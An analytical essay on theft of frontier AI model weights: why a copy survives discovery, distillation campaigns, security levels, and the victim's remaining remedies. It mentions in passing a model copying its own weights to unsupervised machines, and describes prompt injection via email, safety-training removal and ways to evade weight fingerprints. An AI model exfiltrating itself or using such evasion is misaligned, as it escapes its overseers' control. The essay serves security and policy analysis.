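# Why copied AI model weights suit one-shot theft that accepts detection

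## What model weights are and what a thief gains by copying them

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files and can run them has the same model as the company that made it. AI companies, security researchers and members of the US Congress therefore treat the theft of weights as a separate problem. The worry is greatest for frontier models, which researchers at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time.

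A spy inside a network works slowly and carefully because discovery ends the operation. A thief who has copied a model's weights still has them after the theft is detected, and so may care much less about being noticed. Whether this is true depends on what weights are and what a thief can do with them.

### Training a model and running it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text enters as a list of numbers and passes through a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its own table of weights and hands the result to the next, and at the end comes a probability for every token that might follow. Before training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. The developer then feeds in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*. Calculus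 gives the direction in which a small change to any weight *w* would lower the loss, and the training program moves the weight a small step that way:

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text, and later rounds of training turn the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Finding the right numbers this way is expensive, but copying them afterwards costs no more than copying any other files of the same size.

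Running a trained model, which developers call inference, takes only the forward half of the work of training, since the weights stay fixed and the text passes through the layers once for each new token. The RAND researchers cite training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than $0.005 per thousand tokens for inference. (They convert the latter to roughly $0.0065 per word, but must have meant per thousand words, since three words make about four tokens.) At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are from 2024 and both costs have changed since, but the gap is so wide that the exact numbers hardly matter. How much computing power a thief needs depends on how heavily the stolen model is used. Asking it occasional questions takes little, but a government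 that wants to run a hundred thousand copies needs a data centre.

Running even one copy of a frontier model takes several AI chips working together, because the weights fill terabytes, by RAND's estimate, and that is more than a single chip holds in its memory. The thief must also know the architecture, meaning the structure of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND's researchers thought that a thief might infer it from the weights, but Sella Nevo, the study's first author, told Luisa Rodriguez in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that this cannot always be done fully. However, the architecture is a small piece of information that many employees need to know, and an engineer can memorize it. The thief also needs people who understand machine learning well enough to get the model running. Nevo called all of this "fairly small potatoes" compared with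 producing the weights oneself. That seems right for a state or company that already has an AI laboratory. It is less obviously right for a criminal gang, though a gang could sell the files to someone better equipped.

In return the thief escapes the owner's supervision. A company can watch what customers ask of its model and close their accounts, but it cannot watch a copy on someone else's machines. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection either, because, as Nevo pointed out, whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists among the dangers the large-scale redistribution of such an unconstrained version and the loss of potentially years of technological advantage to a rival country. The technological advantage shrinks as newer models appear, but the danger from an unconstrained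 copy, which worries Nevo most, may not, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

### Distillation and algorithmic secrets

Distillation means training a model to imitate another model's answers, without taking its weights. The distiller sends many prompts through the ordinary customer interface and trains on the replies. The quality of the imitation depends on what the distiller asked and on the model and chips they started with. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had run large campaigns of this kind against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress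 rested on capabilities extracted from American models. OpenAI attributes at least the core of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. On 24 and 25 July 2026, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that extracted the model's normally hidden reasoning, and by 28 July it had disabled the campaign. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so only earlier traffic could have gone into that release. OpenAI stressed that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. Once the owner closes the accounts, a distiller keeps the answers already collected but loses access to the model, whereas a thief of weights still has the model itself.

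Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train and build models, held in code, documents and people's heads. They give the thief a method but not a working model, so the thief still needs chips, data and time. But the method may also help the thief to develop models that the victim has not built yet, which stolen weights cannot do directly. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that such secrets are much harder to secure than weights, because a valuable one can be just a couple of lines of code. She added that they could help an adversary to plan better-informed sabotage. A defender who watches for terabytes leaving a network might notice stolen weights but would almost certainly miss a few lines of text.

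### How well laboratories guard their weights

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the RAND study, which draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways of getting at weights and sorts attackers by their resources into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection that would probably defeat operations of that class. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

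| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
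| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 the RAND researchers judged SL5 "currently not possible". Their experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but hardly at all about the top. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

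Most of the study's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to steal the weights secretly, although its list of 38 methods includes armed break-in and military takeover. The benchmarks therefore include a good deal of logging, anomaly detection and searching for intruders. Against a thief who does not mind being detected, these measures help only if someone can act on the alarm in time.

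No laboratory publishes its security level. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group that wants to make SL5 available to American laboratories, informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were well below these levels. This was her personal impression and is now dated. More recent statements are vaguer but hardly more optimistic. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional hearing that the United States could not safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*,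 from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

### The public record

Despite this concern, very few cases are known. RAND's researchers counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports they cite concern a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak early in 2024. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft, as distinct from a leak, as of December 2025, but they warned that security varied across the industry and might not stop sophisticated attackers.

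Legislators have since tried to find out more. In April 2026 US senators wrote to the heads of nine AI companies to ask, among other things, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the letters also asked how many Chinese nationals had access to weights. In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. Alper (2026), in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report, quotes Khanna's warning that a theft by China could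 wipe out the American lead with a single click. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known, a slightly weaker claim than "none confirmed", but names no case.

The closest later parallel involves Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts and runs models for others. At the beginning of October 2026, it reported that attackers had used internal credentials to enter customer accounts and had in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports a second breach on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider. Partly built customer models are very different from a frontier developer's finished weights, but the episode shows that companies other than the original developers also hold valuable weights.

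So thin a record offers little reassurance that quiet thefts haven't happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the public never hears of the vast majority of the attacks they know of by highly resourced states, and skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. A conspicuous theft would be harder to keep out of the record because at least the victim would know about it. A company might still keep silent, and Khanna's request for known attempts is meant to uncover such unreported cases. The record therefore weakly suggests that nobody has yet carried out a conspicuous theft of a frontier model, but it doesn't show whether such a theft would be worthwhile for the thief.

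### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that it would pay has a simple structure. Call a complete, usable set of weights on machines the thief controls a finished copy. The premises are then these:

1. A finished copy survives discovery. When the victim learns of the theft, the thief can go on using the weights.
2. The value of the copy is large beside what discovery costs the thief, whether in prosecutions, sanctions, retaliation or the loss of hacking tools that no longer work once defenders have seen them.
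3. The thief can finish the copy before the victim stops it.
4. The thief does not depend on returning to the victim's network, for the next model or for anything else.

If all four hold, discovery does not defeat the theft, and the thief loses little by accepting it. Staying hidden takes time and often makes the theft fail. The thief should therefore prefer a loud operation (planned for speed and success, with discovery accepted) to a quiet one (planned to stay undiscovered) whenever being loud makes the copying faster or more likely to succeed.

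The premises concern different things, so they can fail separately. The first is mostly a fact about files, and the Meta and Mistral leaks already support it. The third depends on the victim's defences, which differ between laboratories. The second and fourth depend on who the thief is. A group that wants one dangerous model, and has no embassy or export trade to lose, satisfies both fairly easily. A government in a long technological race has more to lose from exposure, and will probably want next year's model too.

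## How a copy differs from continuing access

The claim that a finished copy survives discovery needs a stricter vocabulary than the everyday one. People call a stolen password and a stolen photograph equally "gone", but the owner of the password can change it in a minute. And a photograph of a company's sales targets may be worthless within a year even though nobody can take it back. Three questions keep these matters apart:

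1. **Cancellation:** can the owner cancel, change or disable the stolen thing?
2. **Dependence:** does using it require the owner's systems?
3. **Ageing:** how fast does it lose value by itself, if the owner does nothing?

A stolen thing is irrevocable if the answers on cancellation and dependence are both no. Ageing plays no part in the definition.

Cancellation and dependence usually go together, because the easiest way to cancel something is to stop accepting it on one's own systems. But either can occur without the other. A spy who copies a war plan doesn't need the victim's computers to read it, but the generals can change the plan, which makes the copy outdated. Conversely, a stolen fingerprint that opens a door can't be replaced, but whoever runs the lock can switch it to key cards. The victim has a remedy in each case, so neither theft is irrevocable.

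Something that cannot be revoked can still lose its value within days. Suppose someone copies a film a week before its release. The studio cannot disable the file, which plays on any computer, but the thief has only a week to sell it before everyone can watch the film anyway. Unlike a revoked copy, which would stop working, an aged copy works as before and has lost only its advantage over what others can get. The studio could hasten the ageing by releasing the film early, which would hurt the thief without disabling the file.

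### Access and keys

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders hid a back door in Orion's updates, and GAO (2022), the auditing office of the US Congress, identifies them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, they tested whether they could insert code around September 2019 and inserted the back door on 20 February 2020. About 18,000 customers received corrupted updates between March and June. On 12 December the security company FireEye told SolarWinds about the back door, and SolarWinds issued patches within three days.

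The SolarWinds intrusion is usually said to have gone undetected for about 14 months. That is roughly right for the company's own systems, counting from the tests in autumn 2019, but GAO dates the first breach to as early as January 2019, which makes it nearly two years. Customers had the back door for nine months at most. To stay hidden, the intruders ran the operation through servers in the United States and imitated ordinary network traffic, as SolarWinds reported in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. In June 2020 they removed their code from the company's systems, six months before it learned of the attack. They also used the back door sparingly. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimated that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers, though other counts exceed 200.

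Discovery ended this access, but not immediately. Microsoft (2020) found the malicious software in its own network, isolated it and removed it. Other victims had more difficulty. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, expected removal to be "highly complex and challenging" (*Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*). SC Media reported that when GAO's review came out 13 months after the discovery, the government still could not say conclusively that the intruders had left every affected federal network. An intruder can therefore expect some further access after discovery, but to a network whose owner is now searching for them.

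The Microsoft key stolen by Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft places in China, was easier to cancel. Microsoft used the key to sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so the group could forge tokens for other people's accounts. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a mistake in Microsoft's checks made it work for business and government email too. From mid-May 2023 the group read email at organisations that included the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed about a month later, and Microsoft stopped accepting the key, which made it useless. But Microsoft could do nothing about the emails the group had already downloaded. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the affair, found that there were about 60,000 from the State Department alone.

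An unknown software flaw, or zero-day, falls somewhere in between. Its discoverer can exploit it until the software's maker learns of it and issues a patch. Even then, the flaw loses its value only gradually, as owners install the patch on their machines. By that time, the thief may also have used the flaw to gain another form of access. In 2021, hackers whom the White House linked to China's Ministry of State Security used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, to install small programs that gave them remote control. HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* explains that this control could outlast the patches. Defenders therefore had to patch the flaws and also find anything the hackers had installed.

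### Fingerprints

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. It later put the number of people whose fingerprints were taken at 5.6 million. US officials blamed China. A foreign intelligence service could use the stolen prints to identify a visitor travelling under a false name. No one can revoke the prints for that use, because fingerprints can't be reissued and the service can compare them on its own equipment. The prints also stay useful for as long as the people they belong to keep working. The agency said at the time that the possibilities for misuse were limited but could grow as technology developed, so the prints might even become more valuable.

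The United States still benefited from discovering the theft. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, because Chinese analysts might have compared the stolen State Department records with the list of embassy staff and noticed who was missing from the records. The United States couldn't cancel the data, but it could stop relying on the secrecy that the theft had destroyed. Much stolen intelligence is worth most while the victim doesn't know that the thief has it.

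### Accounts used for distillation

Distillers rely on access that the model's owner can cut off, but the owner cannot reclaim what they have made with it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, so losing any one account hardly mattered. The companies bought access from resellers who replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

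*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, describes the same practice on a larger scale. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. OpenAI and Microsoft were already closing suspicious accounts in early 2025, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But when a provider blocks one route to its model, the distillers' software automatically switches to another, so cancelling every account may not stop the campaign for long.

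However, an owner who has spotted a distiller can do more than close accounts. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can quietly send such customers to a weaker model. Distillers test the answers for signs of tampering. The owner can take these measures only because each new answer has to come from its machines. It can't interfere in this way with answers already collected or with a copy of the weights.

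Access also has an advantage over any copy, because someone with a working account gets each improvement as soon as customers do. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copy of the previous model's weights would not have given MiniMax the new model.

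On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in fact and in law, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American companies have distilled Chinese models. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also objected to the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements, so the dispute is partly about whether the rules were fair. The three companies that Anthropic named had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

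The accusations come from a competitor and its government, and the advisory contains at least one confused claim. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The details of who took what and when therefore call for caution, but the comparison with stolen weights doesn't depend on them.

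### Where weights belong

The table applies the three questions to these cases and to a finished copy of a model's weights. Where a theft yielded two different things, each has its own row.

| Stolen thing | Can the owner cancel it? | Does its use need the owner's systems? | How fast does it lose value by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden presence in a network (SolarWinds) | Yes, by finding and removing it | Yes | Hardly at all, since new material keeps arriving |
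| Signing key (Storm-0558) | Yes, by refusing to accept it | Yes | Hardly at all, as long as the owner's systems go on accepting it |
| Emails already downloaded (Storm-0558) | No | No | In days or decades, depending on what is in them |
| Fingerprints (Office of Personnel Management) | No | No, if the thief only wants to identify people | Over decades |
| Unknown software flaw | Yes, but only machine by machine | Yes, or those of anyone else who runs the unpatched software | Slowly, as users replace the software |
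| Accounts used for distillation | Yes, though new accounts may replace them | Yes | Hardly at all, since they also give access to newer models |
| Answers already collected | No | No | As models surpass the one that gave them |
| Finished copy of model weights | No | No | As equal or better models become available to the thief |

Stolen weights, like stolen fingerprints, cannot be revoked. The owner can change the password to the server they were copied from, retrain the model or withdraw it from sale, but the stolen copy will run exactly as before. The owner cannot switch it off without gaining access to the thief's own machines. However, stolen weights lose their value much faster than stolen fingerprints, because laboratories keep releasing better models.

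Copied weights also differ from the other irrevocable things in the table because the thief can keep using them to produce new work, such as software or translations, for as long as someone supplies chips and electricity. Downloaded emails contain a fixed amount of information, so there is nothing more to learn from them once the thief's analysts have read them all.

The fingerprints lost some of their value when the United States learned of the theft and moved people out of danger, but a copied model writes software for the thief equally well whether or not its maker knows about the theft. A thief might also study the weights to find weaknesses in the service that the victim still offers to customers. A victim who knew of the theft could cancel this part of the copy's value by changing the service, but it is probably a small part for most thieves.

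### A flow and a stock

Economists distinguish a flow, an amount per unit of time, from a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment. Continuing access to a model provides a flow of value, which stops when the access is discovered. A finished copy of the weights is a stock, which the thief still has after the theft is discovered.

The difference is easy to write down. Let *a*(*t*) be what access is worth to the thief per month at time *t*, and let *D* be the moment when discovery ends it. Let *u*(*t*) be what a finished copy is worth per month of use, and let *S* be the moment when the thief finishes copying. Leaving aside any punishment, the totals are:

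value of access = ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *D*

value of the copy = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*, from *S* onwards, provided that *S* comes before *D*

The first sum ends at the moment of discovery, while the second depends on that moment only through its proviso. A spy who relies on continuing access gains from every further day of secrecy, but someone stealing a copy needs secrecy only until the copying is finished, if at all. *u*(*t*) declines as the copy ages, at the same rate whether or not the victim has noticed anything.

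A stolen copy can't be revoked, but it can still be worth less than continuing access, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that access is worth one unit a month, and that a copy starts at the same monthly value but loses half of what remains every six months. Over its whole life the copy is worth 6/ln 2, or a little under nine units, whether or not the victim discovers the theft. Access that lasts 14 months, as in the SolarWinds case, is worth 14 units. But the victim could discover the access and end it at any time, and if that happens after three months, the access is worth only three units.

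Intruders seldom have to choose between a copy and continuing access at the outset, because many intrusions yield both. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that the hackers read SolarWinds staff email and moved files to a machine, and that the company thought they planned to send the files out from there. According to SecurityWeek, the company believed that some of the files contained its source code. Bloomberg Government's *SolarWinds Believes Russian Group Took Data During Cyber-Attack* (2021) reports that SolarWinds acknowledged evidence that the intruders had taken some information. The company patched the back door and replaced the certificate used to verify its software, but it could not recall any information that had already left its network.

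Someone who steals model weights is likely to have continuing access to lose too. To copy the files, the thief has to get into wherever the company keeps them, and that way in may still be open afterward. If the company then discovers the theft, the thief loses whatever else the access would have yielded, perhaps algorithmic secrets or the next model, but that doesn't matter to a thief who wanted only the one model.

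## What the victim can still do after the theft is discovered

A stolen copy keeps running after its owner learns of the theft, but how much that helps the thief depends on what the copy is for. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he calls hastily written, lists possible motives. A thief might remove the model's safety training to misuse it, or sell the model to another state. A thief might also steal an unreleased model, which is most valuable if it speeds up AI research. Activists might publish the weights on principle. The thief could also be the model itself, copying its weights to unsupervised machines.

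As a reader pointed out under the post, the other two items on the list are reasons not to steal. Serving a stolen model to paying customers would earn little, because the original company has more chips and could undercut the thief. The thief could learn the architecture from the weights, but not much else about how the company does its research. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on internal documents, because the thief could get trade secrets out of it by asking. The thief could also study the copy to find attacks on the version that customers still use, or use it to search other people's software for flaws, but the list doesn't give either use its own entry.

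### Running the copy in private

Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that the company uses only internally and that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research too. If OpenAI discovered the theft, it would have no account to close and couldn't query the copy to confirm that it existed. It also couldn't take back any trade secrets the thief had already extracted from the model.

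If the thief has removed the safety training from the copy, discovering the theft doesn't make the model less capable, but it may still help the people who guard against misuse. For example, suppliers of dangerous biological materials could make misuse harder by checking orders more carefully if they knew that some group had a model without safeguards.

### Denying the thief chips

The thief needs chips to run the model privately, and the victim's government can try to keep the thief from getting them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A government can impose or tighten such controls after a theft, so they are one of the few remedies that could still affect a finished copy in private use. But they only limit how many copies the thief can run and how fast, and chips the thief already owns keep working. Smugglers and foreign data centres may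 provide access to more. A thief who is short of memory can also compress the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods shrink a model up to fourfold for everyday use and still preserve it well.

Export controls therefore hurt a thief who wants to run thousands of copies for research or to serve the public, but hardly affect one who wants help with a single weapon. A country already under chip controls suffers much of their effect whether or not anyone knows it has stolen a model, so hiding the theft would only help it avoid any extra restrictions that might follow discovery.

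A government can also apply export controls to a model itself. According to a notice accompanying Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the US government issued a directive suspending all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order can cut off customers, but it can't stop a stolen copy from running in a foreign government's data centre.

### Locks on the weights

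The owner could also try to make the file useless without something the thief lacks. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains how confidential computing narrows this gap. Manufacturers fuse secret keys into the processor, which uses them to encrypt data on its way out. The model runs in a protected area called an enclave, and a remote user can check that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected program. A thief who copies only encrypted files doesn't yet have usable weights, and the owner can keep it that way by re-encrypting its own copy and destroying the old key.

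The owner has to set all this up before the theft, since it can't encrypt a copy on the thief's disk. It also fails if the thief gets the weights in decrypted form. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to an AI chip can probe the hardware and read decrypted weights from its memory, even when the chip supports confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* reports that its experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all the work they considered, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the more radical option of burning the weights permanently into the chip. Even then, a thief could have copied the weights during training, when the developer had them as ordinary files.

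Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, ask whether a lock could travel with the model. In their scheme, every question *x* needs a permit *p*, which the owner computes from the question with a secret key. The locked model *M*′ then behaves as follows:

*M*′(*x*, *p*) = *M*(*x*) if *p* is valid for *x*, and a useless answer otherwise

A thief who had only *M*′ would need the owner's permission for every answer, so the owner could revoke the copy. But the thief can read and change everything in the file. If the permission check is a separate step, the thief can delete it and keep *M*. Designers can make this harder by building the check into the model's calculations, but they can't guarantee that a skilled attacker won't separate the two. Fully homomorphic encryption, which calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, does offer mathematical guarantees. However, it typically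 makes the work 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, which rules it out for large language models.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers. With enough answers, the attacker can use distillation to train a substitute that needs no permits. The number of answers that suffices grows with the model's complexity and with the inverse square of the error the attacker will tolerate, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. OML 1.0, the version they consider ready for use, marks the model so that the owner can recognise it later, but does not lock it.

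### Selling or serving the copy

Someone who serves a stolen model to the public also lets its owner test it. Banerjee suggests training the model to react to a secret phrase, which the owner could later type into a suspected service. Researchers call such a mark a fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) that an owner can also look for existing fingerprints, which are strange inputs that draw a particular reply from this model and no other. That could help a victim who planted nothing before the theft. In 2024, public testing with fingerprints exposed the model Llama3-V as an uncredited derivative of another team's work, and it disappeared from circulation.

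The thief may retrain the copy for ordinary reasons and damage the fingerprints by accident. Cheng and colleagues found that at least half survived further training when they had planted up to about 2,000. If each fingerprint survives with probability *s*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* test questions works is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.5, ten questions expose the copy 99.9 per cent of the time. An owner can therefore tolerate a lot of accidental damage, as long as the fingerprints don't all fail together. But sometimes they do. *DNF* (2026) and *KinGuard* (2026) both report that further training completely erased one older scheme, Chain&Hash. They disagree about another, which *DNF* found intact and *KinGuard* found unreliable. *ForgetMark* (2026) reports that its own fingerprints fade with further training, whereas most of the models in *Prompt2Fingerprint*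 (2026) kept theirs almost perfectly. All four papers propose new designs, so their comparisons with older ones deserve some caution.

Deliberate evasion is a greater danger. Nasery and colleagues played a dishonest host who has the weights and knows how fingerprinting generally works, but doesn't know the secret phrases. Many schemes look for an exact reply, so the host can prevent a match by slightly changing the first words of each answer. If the owner accepts looser matches, the host can change only the words to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability. The host can also refuse questions that look like gibberish. These attacks defeated every fingerprint in eight of the ten schemes tested, and 94 and 65 per cent of fingerprints in the other two, while leaving the model nearly as useful to customers. At a 94 per cent failure rate, six in every hundred fingerprints still work,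 which might be enough for an owner who had planted hundreds.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark placed in the weights themselves. It records the time and the server a copy came from, and takes a tenth of a second to add to one layer. The owner needs the stolen file to read the mark, so it helps if someone publishes or seizes the weights but not if a thief keeps them private. The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. The researchers didn't test whether it survives deliberate removal or the theft described in the same paper, which involves compressing the weights drastically and then repairing them with 50 million to a billion tokens of training.

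These marks give the owner evidence to sue the thief, ask hosting companies to take the model down, or press its government for sanctions, but they don't disable the model. These measures work where the thief has customers, assets or suppliers within reach of a cooperative court. American trade-secret law also covers people who acquire a secret when they know or should know it was stolen, so a public announcement makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. But a foreign government that buys the model in secret need not care, and the announcement may even reassure it that the model is genuine. Banerjee thinks such a buyer might pay over $100 million, though he doubts the weights would be worth that much if freely available models were only months behind.

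The owner can also compete with the thief. Banerjee expects the victim of a theft to release its best model and beat the thief on price. That would ruin a business built on the stolen copy, but it wouldn't stop activists from giving the weights away. In the Mistral leak mentioned earlier, an anonymous user posted the model on Hugging Face for others to download. A site can remove such files, but anyone who has downloaded them still has a copy.

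### Attacking the version still in service

A thief who has the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the model's answers. Nasery and colleagues describe how this calculation can produce odd strings of text that steer a model to a chosen reply. These strings can serve as fingerprints or get around safety training. A thief can remove the stolen copy's safety training by retraining it, so the likely targets of an attack are people who rely on the official version. For instance, a company's AI assistant that reads incoming email might follow instructions an attacker has hidden there. The thief can perfect the attack on the copy, where the owner can't monitor it, and then use it on the real service.

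An owner who discovers the theft can take away much of the thief's advantage. It can filter out text that looks unnatural, which Nasery and colleagues found easy to do for the odd strings used as fingerprints, but a filter may miss an attack written in ordinary language. It can also retrain the model against the attacks it expects, though a lightly retrained model may keep some of its old faults. Withdrawing the model and offering a different one works best, but customers lose a model on which they may have built their own products. An owner who doesn't know about the theft has no special reason to do any of this, so the thief keeps an exact replica of the target until the owner replaces the model in the normal course of business.

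### Searching other people's software for flaws

A thief could use a stolen model that is good at finding software flaws to break into thousands of other organisations. The owner still has the same model, so it can search the same software and warn its maintainers. Project Glasswing shows how well this might work, although it wasn't a response to a theft. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners, because it judged that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The partners therefore had a head start on attackers with similar tools, but the victim of a theft would not.

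Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. In open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but this presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

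By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, with just 15 of those fixes added since early September. Cornelißen's German analysis, *Glasswing* (2026), explains that the 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch. He adds that VulnCheck sells data on such flaws, and that neither count includes flaws that partners quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

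Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. If he is right, an attacker would gain less from stealing Mythos than Anthropic's account suggests. But by Anthropic's own figures, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch after seven months, though maintainers hadn't had long to fix some of them.

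A victim that rushed out thousands of warnings after a theft would run into the same shortage of maintainers. OpenSSL encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, its team used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70. The US government launched a programme called Gold Eagle in July to receive and patch flaws faster, and industry has formed several coalitions for the same purpose, but a thief needs only one flaw that the target hasn't patched.

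### When the thief still has reason to hide

After discovering the theft, the owner can't stop the thief from running the copy in private, removing its safety training or publishing it, though chip controls can limit the scale of private use. The owner has some recourse if the thief serves the model, attacks the official version or exploits software flaws, because these uses bring the thief into contact with customers, courts or computers that other people control. A private sale falls in between, since the buyer keeps the copy but the seller may face punishment.

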